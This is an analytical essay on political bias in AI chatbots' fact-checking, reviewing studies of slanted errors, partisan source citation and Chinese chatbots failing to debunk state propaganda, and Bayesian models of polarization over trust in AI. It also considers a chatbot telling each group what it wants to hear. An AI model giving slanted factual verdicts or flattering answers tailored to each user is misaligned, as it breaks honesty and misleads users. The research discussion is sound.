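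Anthropic says it trains Claude to be even-handed and to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth. Evaluators can check this by making matching requests about one topic associated with the left and one associated with the right. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a version of this test in which an evaluator compares the two responses, scores any asymmetry from 0 to 2 and records which side it favours. This can catch loaded language, but a chatbot could pass while getting facts wrong, or fail because it accurately described two politicians with very different records. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, objects that the companies are "essentially grading their own homework".

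### From slanted opinions to wrong verdicts

A chatbot that gives a left-wing answer about the ideal tax rate will not necessarily deny a true claim about a left-wing senator. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two deliberately slanted chatbots. They told one to adopt a left-wing outlook and the other a right-wing one, and limited each to news outlets of its own leaning. People who used either chatbot still came to trust true headlines more and false headlines less. The headlines were balanced for truth and political leaning, so this result would have been very unlikely if the slant had decided most of the verdicts.

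Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, looked for political slant in AI models' errors. They had four models answer questions about 21,727 American news articles, using only the article in question, and identified the sentences it did not support. These made up 7.8% of GPT-4o-Mini's sentences and 21.3% of those from a small DeepSeek model. A second program classed 67.5% of the unsupported sentences as left-leaning. Even for right-leaning articles, the share was 63.2%.

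This is the most direct evidence that a political lean affects models' statements of fact, but it has weaknesses. An unsupported sentence may still be true. The program that judged political leaning was trained on whole articles, had to label every sentence left or right, and was far from perfect. If it tended to label bland sentences as left-leaning, it would have created some of the apparent drift. The models are also small and old by late 2026 standards.

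A German test shows that even a lopsided pattern of denials can be hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found that GPT was too ready to reject claims about the far-right party AfD. The paper calls this a political bias, though it also considers whether the model's settings explain it better. Rejecting a false claim is correct, and whether it helps the AfD depends on whether the claim was flattering.

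Audits of the sources that chatbots cite are weaker evidence. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, asked seven chatbots election questions and found that 48.2% of 168 answers cited partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although NewsGuard had tested six of each. Only one answer called a cited site partisan. ChatGPT cited such sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers.

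NPR found a similar problem in October 2026. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a network of sites that pose as local news and promote Democratic candidates, while Google's products avoided promoting those sites. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) adds that the network appeared in about half of ChatGPT's test answers and that one site consisted of 16 stories about a single candidate. NPR could not identify who ran the sites.

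A conservative could reasonably treat both audits as grounds for caution about ChatGPT on local races, but they are poor grounds for suspecting OpenAI of taking sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so a politically neutral chatbot might also have cited them more. Anyone who publishes enough material online can bias a chatbot without its maker's help, and the bias may favor the other side in the next campaign.

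The left has similar grounds for suspicion about Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Musk's company. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that its entries on American and British legislators tend to cite fewer high-quality sources and more low-quality ones than Wikipedia's. Its entries on Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal, both on the left, gave alleged controversies more prominence than Wikipedia's did. Two entries are too few to show that Grokipedia treats politicians on the right better.

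Several alarming figures measure accuracy rather than bias. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, and in nearly 52% of Grok's. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could reproduce the fact-checking site PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. Standard models scored only 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But PolitiFact uses six ratings, so a model lost marks for confusing "mostly true" with "half true", whichever party benefited.

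DeVerna and colleagues also found that the sources the models cited leaned strongly liberal. They measured an outlet's lean by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it on Twitter, so even an accurate outlet with mostly Democratic readers would count as liberal. Nearly 99% of the cited news sources were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

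Mistakes can justify as much discounting as bias. A correction from an unbiased chatbot with 80% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as one from a chatbot with 95% accuracy and a 20% chance of bias against the claim.

The clearest link between a maker's situation and its chatbot's factual answers comes from China. NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims promoted by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts, and they failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). Six chatbots popular in the United States failed about a quarter of the time on 15 falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia in the test of foreign propaganda that Huo described. Pressure on the makers may not be the only cause, since Huo also cites research in *Nature* finding that models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, apparently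 because state-controlled media shape so much of the Chinese text they learn from.

Both tests used only false claims, so they can show that a chatbot accepts propaganda but not that it denies inconvenient truths. The second error most reduces the weight of a correction.

### What values of b the evidence supports

Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of b for American politics. About 67% of GPT-4o-Mini's unsupported sentences leaned left and 33% leaned right, a surplus equal to 2.6% of everything it wrote. For the DeepSeek model, the surplus was 8.4%. If impartial mistakes fall equally on both sides, bias accounts for the surplus. Since a biased verdict is right by chance about half the time, b would be roughly twice the surplus, or 0.05 to 0.17. This calculation treats sentences about an article as verdicts on a claim, so it gives only an order of magnitude. For a mainstream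 American chatbot on a contested political claim, a reasonable working estimate is 0.05 to 0.2.

The same conversion works for the Chinese chatbots' 53% failure rate. If they would have failed on 5% to 25% of the claims without any bias, b is about 0.4 to 0.5. No comparable test exists for Grok on claims about Musk, so its range in the table is a guess based on the February incident and the owner's obvious interest.

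| Chatbot and disputed claim | b | a | Likelihood ratio of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, claim that hurts Democrats | 0.05–0.2 | 0.8 | 11–4.6 |
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, claim that hurts Republicans | 0.05–0.2 | 0.2 | 16–10 |
| Grok, claim that hurts Musk | 0.2–0.5 | 1 | 4–1.9 |
| Chinese chatbot, claim that hurts China's government | 0.4–0.5 | 1 | 2.3–1.9 |

The table keeps accuracy at 0.95. It sets a at 0.8 or 0.2 for the first three chatbots because most measurements find a left-wing lean. That lean varies by topic and can reverse depending on the audience. For Grok on ordinary party politics, Forum AI's audit suggests swapping the two values. The last row assumes that Chinese chatbots are as biased against claims that hurt the government as they are in favour of claims that help it.

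How much to suspect a chatbot's answer depends on the subject as well as the maker. Wang and colleagues found that models invented more when they were less certain, and that for two of the four, the inventions also leaned further left as uncertainty grew. Bias is therefore more likely to affect answers about a fresh rumour or an obscure local race than answers that official records can settle. A senator's attendance is on record, so if the senator is a Democrat and the chatbot is ChatGPT, the reader has good reason to set b near 0.05. The chatbot's denial should then lower her belief in the post from 0.70 to about 0.18.

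## Why can one correction drive groups apart over the AI?

So far, the reader with the post about the senator has decided how far to suspect the chatbot before reading its verdict, but the verdict is also evidence about the chatbot. If she was fairly sure that the senator had missed those votes, a denial should make her question the chatbot as well as the post. Someone who already doubted the post has much less reason to question the chatbot. Revising both beliefs together is called joint inference, and it can lead two groups that began with the same opinion of an AI to very different opinions of it without either group reasoning badly.

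People judge a source by what it says. In two experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they had expected.

### One denial, two conclusions

Suppose two groups see the chatbot call the post false. Believers had given the post a 0.8 probability of being true, and doubters 0.2. Both groups assume that the chatbot is right 95% of the time if unbiased, that any bias runs against the post (a = 1), and that the probability of bias, b, is 0.3.

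In 300 of every 1,000 hypothetical cases that match either group's beliefs, the chatbot is biased and denies the post whatever the facts. In the other 700 it is unbiased, and the number of denials depends on how often the post is true.

| | Believers | Doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Denials by a biased chatbot | 300 | 300 |
| Correct denials by an unbiased chatbot | 133 | 532 |
| Mistaken denials by an unbiased chatbot | 28 | 7 |
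| All denials | 461 | 839 |
| Probability that the chatbot is biased, after a denial | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Probability that the post is true, after a denial | 0.58 | 0.08 |

People who believed the post expected an unbiased chatbot to confirm it. When the chatbot doesn't, the likely explanations are that the post is false or that the chatbot is biased, and believers should raise the probability of both. Doubters expected a denial, so they learn little about the chatbot from it.

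The correction partly works, narrowing the gap between the groups over the post from 0.60 to 0.50. But it opens a gap of 0.29 over the chatbot, where there was none. Both groups became more suspicious of the chatbot, yet they moved further apart after seeing the same evidence, which is called belief polarization. Doubters also have some reason for suspicion, because a biased chatbot was certain to deny the post and an unbiased one was not.

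The effect is strongest for people who were nearly certain. Someone who began with a 0.99 probability that the post about the senator was true should lower it only to 0.97 after the denial. But she should become much more suspicious of the chatbot, now thinking it biased with probability 0.88.

The correction divides the groups less when the chatbot has a good reputation. With b at 0.05, the low end of the estimate for mainstream American chatbots, the believers' confidence in the post falls from 0.8 to 0.29. After the correction, believers put the probability that the chatbot is biased at 0.19, and doubters put it at 0.06. The gap between them is close to its widest when b starts at 0.3, and it narrows again when both groups are already fairly sure of bias.

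Believers can also go wrong by using their new suspicion to weigh the same correction again. If they put 0.65 into the likelihood-ratio formula instead of 0.3, their confidence in the post would be 0.73 rather than 0.58. That counts the evidence twice, because the 0.58 already allows for the possibility that the chatbot was biased.

### How the disagreement spreads to a new claim

A second post accuses the senator of padding her expenses. Neither group has heard the story before, and both give it a probability of 0.5. The chatbot says it is false. This correction has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for believers, who now set b at 0.65, and about 2.5 for doubters. Believers end at 0.40 and doubters at 0.29, so their disagreement about her attendance has led them to disagree about her expenses too.

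This result requires bias to be a lasting trait of the chatbot, an assumption that made no difference for a single correction. If both groups were instead certain that the chatbot takes sides on a random 30% of posts, they would learn nothing from the first denial about the next one, and both would end at 0.26 on the expenses story.

The new claim must also favor the same side as the old one. If the second post had attacked the senator's opponent, both groups would give a denial its full weight and end at 0.05, however much they disagreed about the chatbot.

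### When beliefs can rationally move in opposite directions

In the worked example, the two groups always moved in the same direction by different amounts. In a much-cited 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, the groups moved in opposite directions. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not, and each side became more convinced that it had been right. Many psychologists took this as plain evidence of irrationality.

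Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when that verdict is too quick. They consider two people who agree about which factors matter, which factors influence which, and how strongly. The two differ only in the probabilities they start with for the root factors, meaning those that nothing else in the model influences. Jern and colleagues call it contrary updating when the same evidence raises one person's belief in a hypothesis and lowers the other's. They prove that this cannot happen if either of these conditions holds:

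- Once the truth or falsity of the hypothesis is given, the two people's different starting beliefs make no difference to how probable they find the evidence.
- Given each person's starting beliefs, the evidence is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, so neither of them changes their mind.

The first condition holds when every path of influence from a root factor to the evidence runs through the hypothesis. Contrary updating becomes possible when another factor can influence the evidence without going through the hypothesis. In one example from Jern and colleagues, two doctors read the same cholesterol test. High cholesterol points to one disease if the patient's blood sugar is low and to another if blood sugar is high, so doctors with different hunches about blood sugar can draw opposite conclusions. Jern and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that every network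 that meets neither condition allows contrary updating for some choice of probabilities.

When an AI corrects a post, its verdict depends on both the truth of the claim and the chatbot's bias. Because bias affects the verdict directly, two groups could rationally move in opposite directions after seeing the same correction. But suspected bias alone never justifies treating a correction as evidence for the claim it rejects. For the groups to move in opposite directions, one of them must hold another kind of belief, such as a strong suspicion that the chatbot habitually asserts the opposite of the truth.

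The two groups can update in opposite directions about whether the chatbot is biased, even if neither expects the bias to favour a particular side. Suppose both still put b at 0.3 but set a at 0.5, so they expect a biased chatbot to deny the post half the time. Believers expect an unbiased one to deny it only 23% of the time, while doubters expect 77%. After the denial, the believers' suspicion that the chatbot is biased rises from 0.30 to 0.48, while the doubters' falls to 0.22.

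Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, give the exact rule for Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one affirms the claim with a fixed probability, whatever the facts. They assume that a listener's initial belief about the claim is independent of her initial belief about the source. A single report then moves everyone's belief about the claim in the same direction, but it can raise one listener's confidence in the source and lower another's. A denial lowers a listener's confidence in the source if her prior for the claim is higher than the probability that an unreliable source would affirm it, and raises her confidence if her prior is lower. In the first worked example, a biased chatbot would never have affirmed the post, so both groups became more suspicious of the chatbot.

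The independence assumption is reasonable for a claim about a senator's attendance record, but it fails when the claim is about the AI's maker. If a chatbot denies that its maker edits its political answers, whether the denial is true and whether the chatbot is honest are almost the same question.

Henderson and Gebharter show that beliefs about the claim can polarize too when several independent sources give conflicting reports. The listeners must differ in how reliable they think the sources are. Different priors on the claim are never enough, and listeners who began by agreeing about the claim can still polarize. In the simplest case, one source affirms the claim, another denies it, and unreliable sources affirm and deny equally often. Each listener then moves towards the source she trusts more. This case is also the most favourable to polarization, yet polarization occurs for only a quarter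 of the possible combinations of trust.

A single correction can create this difference in trust. In the expenses story, both groups began at 0.5. Both also think a newspaper is twice as likely to report the story if it is true as if it is false. If the newspaper reports it as true before the chatbot denies it, believers, who now trust the chatbot less, end at 0.58, and doubters end at 0.45. The groups now disagree about whether the story is probably true, even though they agreed about the story and the newspaper and heard the same two reports.

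Beliefs about whether sources are independent can have a similar effect. Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, gave 351 British participants conflicting verdicts on a politician's guilt from two groups of commentators. They report that beliefs can polarize when people disagree about which group's members are more independent of each other. Their simulations also include a form of joint inference, in which an ideal reasoner more strongly suspects a group's members of relying on a common source when their shared claim is less plausible.

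It is uncertain how often any of this happens outside a model. When Jern and colleagues filled in the probabilities of suitable networks at random, between 5% and 12% of trials produced divergence, which they define as contrary updating that drives two people further apart. So divergence doesn't depend on unusual probabilities, but these trials were not a sample of real disputes.

Their experiment gives better evidence of whether people reason this way. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four invented diseases were, followed by two conflicting test results, and asked which class of disease the patient had. Some participants saw results that should have made them surer of their first diagnosis. When Jern and colleagues pointed out that the tests could not both be accurate and asked which was more likely to be right, 43% of this group became surer, compared with 22% of a control group.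 Without that prompt, the most common response (40%) was to become less sure, which was the wrong direction. People are sensitive to the logic, but many do not follow it even when they have no stake in the answer.

### Reading an authority's motives from its corrections

The worked example sorts chatbots into biased and unbiased ones, but a real source may care about the truth and also want to hurt one side. *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization* (Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe, 2024) models observers who try to infer both motives. Its main example is an election authority that debunks claims of fraud. The model uses inverse planning, in which observers imagine how an authority with particular motives would act, then reason backwards from the action to the motives.

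The imagined authority either debunks a claim or does nothing, and compares the utility of the two:

utility = bias weight × effect on the target + accuracy weight × accuracy value.

The target is the side that the claim comes from. Debunking the claim has an effect of −1 on the target, and doing nothing has an effect of 0. The bias weight runs from −0.5, for an authority that gains by harming the target, to 0.5, for one that wants to protect it. The accuracy weight measures, from 0 to 1, how much the authority cares about the truth. If L is the probability that the claim is true, the accuracy value is −L for debunking and −(1 − L) for doing nothing. An authority that cares only about accuracy therefore prefers to debunk whenever L is below one half.

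The authority usually picks the option with the higher utility, but not always. Under the softmax rule, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its utility multiplied by a constant, β. A larger β makes the choice more consistent, and Radkani and colleagues set it to 10. With two options, the rule simplifies to

natural log of the odds of debunking = 10 × [accuracy weight × (1 − 2L) − bias weight].

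The table applies this to three authorities. Its last column shows how many times more likely each authority is to debunk a claim that is probably false than one that is probably true.

| Authority | Probability of debunking if L = 0.2 | Probability of debunking if L = 0.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about accuracy (0.8), no bias | 0.992 | 0.008 | about 120 |
| Cares little about accuracy (0.2), biased against the target (−0.3) | 0.985 | 0.858 | about 1.1 |
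| Cares about accuracy (0.8), biased in favour of the target (0.3) | 0.858 | 0.0004 | about 2,100 |

An authority that wants to protect the target will debunk the target's claims only when they are very likely false, so its debunking is the most informative of the three. In Young and de-Wit's model, a denial that goes against a source's bias gets the same weight as one from a source that nobody suspects. Here it gets more weight, which may help explain why their participants gave such statements more weight than their model predicted.

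Observers cannot see L or either of the weights. They begin with a range of possible values for each, see the authority debunk a claim, and use Bayes' rule to revise all three together. They raise the probability of values that made debunking likely and lower the probability of the others.

Radkani and colleagues ran 243 pairs of simulations. In each pair, proponents thought that claims from one side were 80% likely to be true on average, and opponents thought 20%. The two groups held identical beliefs about the authority and watched it debunk five claims from that side. The 243 pairs covered every combination of three settings for each of five variables: the groups' certainty about the topic, their estimates of the authority's accuracy and bias weights, and their certainty about each of those estimates.

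The groups came to agree about the topic in only a minority of the pairs. Most often they stayed apart, and in some of those pairs they also came to disagree about the authority. Debunking reduced the disagreement over the topic under three conditions:

- The groups were uncertain of their differing views on the topic.
- They believed that the authority cared strongly about accuracy, especially if they were sure of it.
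- They believed that the authority was biased in favour of the claims it debunked, again especially if they were sure of it.

The conditions also interact. If the groups thought the authority cared little about accuracy, being unsure about the topic no longer helped. If they only vaguely believed it favoured the debunked side, proponents quickly decided that it was really biased against them. But "minority" describes the grid of settings that Radkani and colleagues chose, so we can infer little from it about how often real corrections fail.

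Each pair of groups then moved on to a related topic, on which both groups began at 0.5 and were very unsure. After five more debunkings, the gap between the groups ranged from almost nothing to about 0.3, with a median of 0.077 and the middle half of the results between 0.039 and 0.134. Disagreement did spread to the new topic, but the typical gap was only about an eighth of the original 0.6. In a few simulations, the authority regained some of the proponents' trust on the new topic.

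Debunking never backfired in the simulations by making anyone more confident in the debunked claims. Because the accuracy weight in the equation is never negative, a higher L cannot raise the odds of debunking. Observers who reason with this model can therefore never treat debunking as a sign that a claim is true. Radkani and colleagues say that a backfire would require modeling observers who think an authority may gain from spreading falsehoods.

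One shortcut may make the simulated groups too easy to persuade. After each debunking, the program summarises the accuracy weight, the bias weight and the beliefs about the topic separately, which discards the links between them. In the worked example, a believer should remember that *if* the post is true, the chatbot is probably biased. A second, independent denial of the same post should then lower her belief in the post only from 0.58 to 0.56. If she forgets the link, her belief drops to 0.49.

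A larger limitation is that Radkani and colleagues did not compare the debunking model with human judgements. The closest test is of the earlier punishment model they adapted it from. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) invented societies in which an authority harshly punished an unfamiliar act, "daxing", on four successive days. They first told 57 participants that daxing was wrong and 56 that it was harmless, and told neither group anything about the authority's motives. On seven-point scales, the groups ended 2.0 points apart about the act and 1.7 points apart about whether the authority cared about justice.

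Prior trust in the authority changed the outcome. Another 52 participants knew nothing about daxing but had learned that the authority cared about justice. They ended in almost complete agreement with the people who thought daxing was wrong. This is good evidence that when an authority judges an act, people draw conclusions about both the act and the authority at once. But the participants had no loyalties in these imaginary societies, and punishing someone differs from saying that a claim is false.

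### From public authorities to AI

The model can apply to a chatbot even if the chatbot has no motives. Radkani and colleagues point out that the imagined decision process has to match only what observers believe, not how the authority really decides. The model therefore applies if people think that the aims of someone, most obviously the chatbot's makers, shape its verdicts.

Some evidence suggests that people consider a machine's makers when they judge what it does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI that hacked bank accounts. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the harm, even though the developer was far back in the chain of events. Including the developer reduced the causal role they gave the human user but not the AI's. People may therefore hold both a chatbot and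 its makers responsible, so suspicion of either could affect how they read a correction.

In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found across five studies that people rated an AI more favourably than a human in the role of upholding existing moral rules, because they attributed fewer ulterior motives to it. If this extended to political fact-checking, a chatbot would start with a lower b than a human fact-checker, and its corrections would open smaller gaps. But applying an agreed rule is less contentious than ruling on a claim about a senator, and a user who associates the chatbot with a particular billionaire may be more suspicious of its motives.

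The debunking model also assumes that the authority weighs the truth of each claim before it acts. But an AI's makers mostly settle their priorities in advance, and the chatbot then judges millions of claims that they never see. Some of the chatbot's bias may also be unintended. The simpler calculation with b avoids this problem because it assumes only that a biased chatbot would deny the claim whatever the facts. It also allows for honest mistakes through q. The debunking model has no separate term for them, so an observer who used it might take a chatbot's mistake as a sign that its makers don't care about the truth.

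An election authority chooses which claims to debunk, so debunking five of one party's claims may reveal something about its priorities. A chatbot normally answers whatever a user asks. If a conservative checks five conservative claims and the chatbot rejects them all, the user chose the claims, so only the verdicts can count as evidence of bias.

Besides debunking a claim or doing nothing, a chatbot can also confirm it or decline to answer. In the first worked example, a confirmation would have ruled out bias, because a biased chatbot would never have confirmed that post. When Radkani and colleagues simulated an authority that debunked one claim and stayed silent about four, two groups that would otherwise have agreed that the claims were false moved towards believing them. A chatbot's refusal need not mislead people in this way if they know that it refuses all such questions.

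The groups must also see the same correction. Public replies on X meet this condition better than private chats, where a chatbot may adjust its answer to the user. If a chatbot tells each group what that group wants to hear, both may trust it more while disagreeing more about the facts.

Finally, the simulated groups began with the same view of the authority. That may be realistic for a new chatbot from an unfamiliar company, but it is much less realistic for Grok. He and colleagues cite preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand in which Republican users of X tended to choose Grok over Perplexity for fact-checks. If that choice reflects trust, the two parties trust Grok to different degrees before it corrects anything, and a correction that conflicts with another source can divide them over the claim being checked.

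## Can people learn from experience whether an AI is biased?

Two groups can come to disagree about a chatbot after it denies a single claim, but regular users see hundreds of its verdicts. If both groups kept watching the same chatbot, they might eventually form the same opinion of it from its record.

### When shared evidence produces agreement

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, two people who start with different beliefs and watch the same endless stream of evidence will come to make the same predictions about the rest of it. The main condition, according to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, is roughly that neither person rules out anything the other considers possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes such people as rational and "not too opinionated".

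Suppose two readers disagree about whether a chatbot treats Republican posts fairly. One thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it is biased against them, with b = 0.15, and the other thinks the probability is 0.2. Both think that if it isn't biased, it is fair and has an accuracy of 0.95. They test it on 40 Republican posts that official records have since shown to be true. A fair chatbot would deny about 5% of these posts, and a biased one would deny about 19% (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15).

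If the chatbot denies two of the 40, that result is about 32 times more likely from a fair chatbot than from the biased one. The first reader's suspicion should fall from 0.8 to 0.11, and the second's from 0.2 to below 0.01. Another 40 posts with the same result would bring the first reader's below 0.01 too. But a reader who was certain of the bias from the start would learn nothing, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1.

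The readers agreed so quickly because they knew which posts were true and exactly how often each kind of chatbot would deny a true one. Chatbot users rarely know either of these things.

### When people are unsure what the evidence means

In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) studied people who are uncertain how evidence relates to the truth. In one example, a country may have a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof of one, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. Similarly, if a chatbot rejects three of a politician's claims, people have a reason to doubt the politician, but if it rejects 2,000 in a row, they may start to doubt the chatbot.

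In their model, two people want to know whether the world is in state A or state B, and both see the same long series of signals. The textbook version assumes that they know how often each signal appears in each state, so the long-run frequency reveals the state. Acemoglu and colleagues assume instead that each person expects some frequencies more than others but rules none out. After enough signals, both know the frequency exactly, and their beliefs settle at

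final odds of B = prior odds of B × (how strongly the person expected that frequency in B ÷ how strongly she expected it in A).

Suppose two readers each give a probability of 0.5 that a chatbot is biased, and then learn that it denies 30% of Republican posts. One thinks this rate is twice as likely from a biased chatbot as from a fair one, and the other thinks it is half as likely. Their probabilities of bias become 0.67 and 0.33, and further verdicts will not bring them closer, because they disagree about what explains the rate. They agree that the chatbot will deny about 30% of future Republican posts, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees only this kind of agreement about predictions.

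Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for every textbook model of this kind, some vanishingly small uncertainty about the frequencies makes both people almost certain they will end up with substantially different beliefs. Each can be nearly sure of learning the truth herself while expecting the other person to miss it.

Only some kinds of uncertainty have this effect. In the cases that have been fully characterised, disagreement can persist if the probability people give to a frequency shrinks slowly with its distance from the one they expect, but not if it shrinks as fast as in a normal distribution. When the uncertainty is small, the two people's beliefs stay very close for long periods before they separate, so the failure matters mostly in theory for people with slight doubts about a chatbot. People who suspect its makers of taking sides have larger doubts, and they may never reach that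 long period of agreement.

### Two explanations for the same flags

Arguments about whether a fact-checker is biased often begin with how frequently it flags each side's posts. Suppose an AI flags 30% of Republican posts as false and 15% of Democratic ones. One observer concludes that the AI is biased against Republicans, and another that Republicans post more falsehoods.

If f is the share of a party's posts that are false, an unbiased AI with an accuracy of 0.95 flags a share of 0.95f + 0.05(1 − f). An AI biased against Republicans works the same way except when its bias decides the verdict, in which case it flags every Republican post and no Democratic ones. Each row of the table describes a world in which the AI would flag exactly 30% of Republican posts and 15% of Democratic posts.

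| b | False share of Republican posts | False share of Democratic posts | Probability that a flagged Republican post is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 11.1% | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 23.7% | 12.0% | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 19.1% | 13.0% | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 8.3% | 15.3% | 0.27 |

Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data cannot show which explanation is right. The likelihood ratio between any two rows is 1, so a million more flags would leave an observer exactly as confident in each row as she was at the start. Which row she favors therefore depends only on her prior, and the choice makes a large practical difference. A flagged Republican post is very probably false if the AI is fair, but slightly more likely to be true than false if b is 0.15.

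The same problem arises with social media companies' penalties. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* that unbiased policies will penalise one side more if it shares more misinformation. They first studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. The Oxford Internet Institute's *social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* summarises their conclusion that unequal penalties are not in themselves evidence of biased policies. But since unequal penalties are not evidence of fair policies either, someone has to judge which posts were false to tell the two apart, and critics may distrust that judge as well.

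In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) tried to avoid this objection by using Community Notes, which X displays only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Among English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024, Republican posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democratic posts. Contributors had also proposed more notes on Republican posts, perhaps for partisan reasons, but raters found 10.4% of those notes helpful, compared with 6.8% of the notes on Democratic posts. If partisan attacks explained the gap, raters should have found a smaller share of the notes on Republican posts helpful.

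This favours the upper rows of the table over the row with equal falsehood rates. It can't give the exact shares, because contributors choose which posts to write about. *Request a Note* (2025) found that even among posts on which users had requested a note, those by Republicans were more likely to receive one, and describes the difference as hard to interpret.

### Judging an AI by one's own reasoning

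To choose between the rows, an observer needs some way of judging whether the AI was right. She can always use her own reasoning. She will come to trust the AI if its verdicts usually match her conclusions, and to think it unreliable if it keeps rejecting claims that seem true to her.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who learn in this way and mistakenly assume that their own reasoning has no political bias. These people face a long series of questions, such as how well masks work or how much fraud an election involved, and never see the true answers. The model describes each source, and each person's own reasoning, by two correlations, one with the truth and one with a party's line.

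Consider a conservative whose reasoning correlates 0.2 with the truth and 0.15 with the conservative line. The party line in this example has no correlation with the truth. She can observe only how closely a source's reports match her own conclusions, which is

match = 0.2 × source's correlation with the truth + 0.15 × source's correlation with the party line.

Because she believes that her reasoning is unbiased, she attributes a source's entire correlation with her conclusions to the truth, and divides it by 0.2 to estimate the source's correlation with the truth. A purely partisan source, whose reports follow the conservative line and are unrelated to the truth, correlates 0.15 with her conclusions, so she estimates its correlation with the truth as 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. A neutral source whose true correlation is 0.6 correlates 0.12 with her conclusions, so she correctly estimates 0.6. She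 therefore trusts the partisan source more than the neutral one.

The table adds an accurate chatbot that leans slightly left, and a liberal with the opposite bias.

| Source | Correlation with the truth | Correlation with the conservative line | Apparent correlation with the truth, to the conservative | Apparent correlation with the truth, to the liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral source | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
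| Purely conservative source | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Chatbot leaning slightly left | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The chatbot is the best source of the three, but the conservative ranks it below the partisan source. The liberal's −0.75 means he regards the conservative source as anti-reliable. People who misjudge their own bias can therefore learn from ordinary experience to treat a source's reports as evidence for the opposite.

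These examples satisfy two conditions that Gentzkow and colleagues impose. The person's reasoning is no more correlated with the party line than with the truth, and the absolute values of each source's correlations with the truth and the party line add up to at most 1. The evidence therefore never contradicts her belief that she is unbiased. Following both the neutral and partisan sources would not expose her mistake either. Explaining how well her conclusions match theirs requires her reasoning to have a correlation with the truth of at least 0.19, and she believes it has 0.2.

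The distortion is large because her reasoning is weak, not because her bias is strong. If her reasoning correlated 0.6 with the truth and still only 0.15 with the party line, she would estimate the partisan source's accuracy at 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25.

If she also knows the conservative party line on each question, her mistake leads to others. She notices that her own conclusions follow that line more than chance would explain and, because she thinks she is unbiased, infers that it correlates 0.75 with the truth. She therefore expects an honest source to agree with the conservative line often. The neutral source doesn't, so she concludes that it leans strongly left. After allowing for what she believes is the truth, she estimates its correlation with the conservative line at about −0.68.

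People can also become overconfident. Suppose someone thinks her reasoning might correlate as much as 0.25 with the truth, and she finds a source that correlates 0.8 with the truth and 0.6 with the party line. Because the source matches her reasoning closely, she concludes that her reasoning does reach 0.25. She then believes that this source is perfectly accurate and that a source which really is perfectly accurate correlates only 0.8 with the truth.

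Giving up all trust in her own reasoning would not help her, because without something she takes to be a guide to the truth, she could never tell an accurate source from one that is useless or always wrong. Gentzkow and colleagues show that their main results still hold if people admit to a small bias, as long as they underestimate it. These are mathematical results about ideal reasoners with unlimited experience, so they show how trust can go wrong but not how often it does.

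### Why a varied diet of sources may not help

In the model, consulting sources from both sides can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or make it worse. A person who sees every source still decides how much weight to give each, and can combine their reports into a version that suits her bias.

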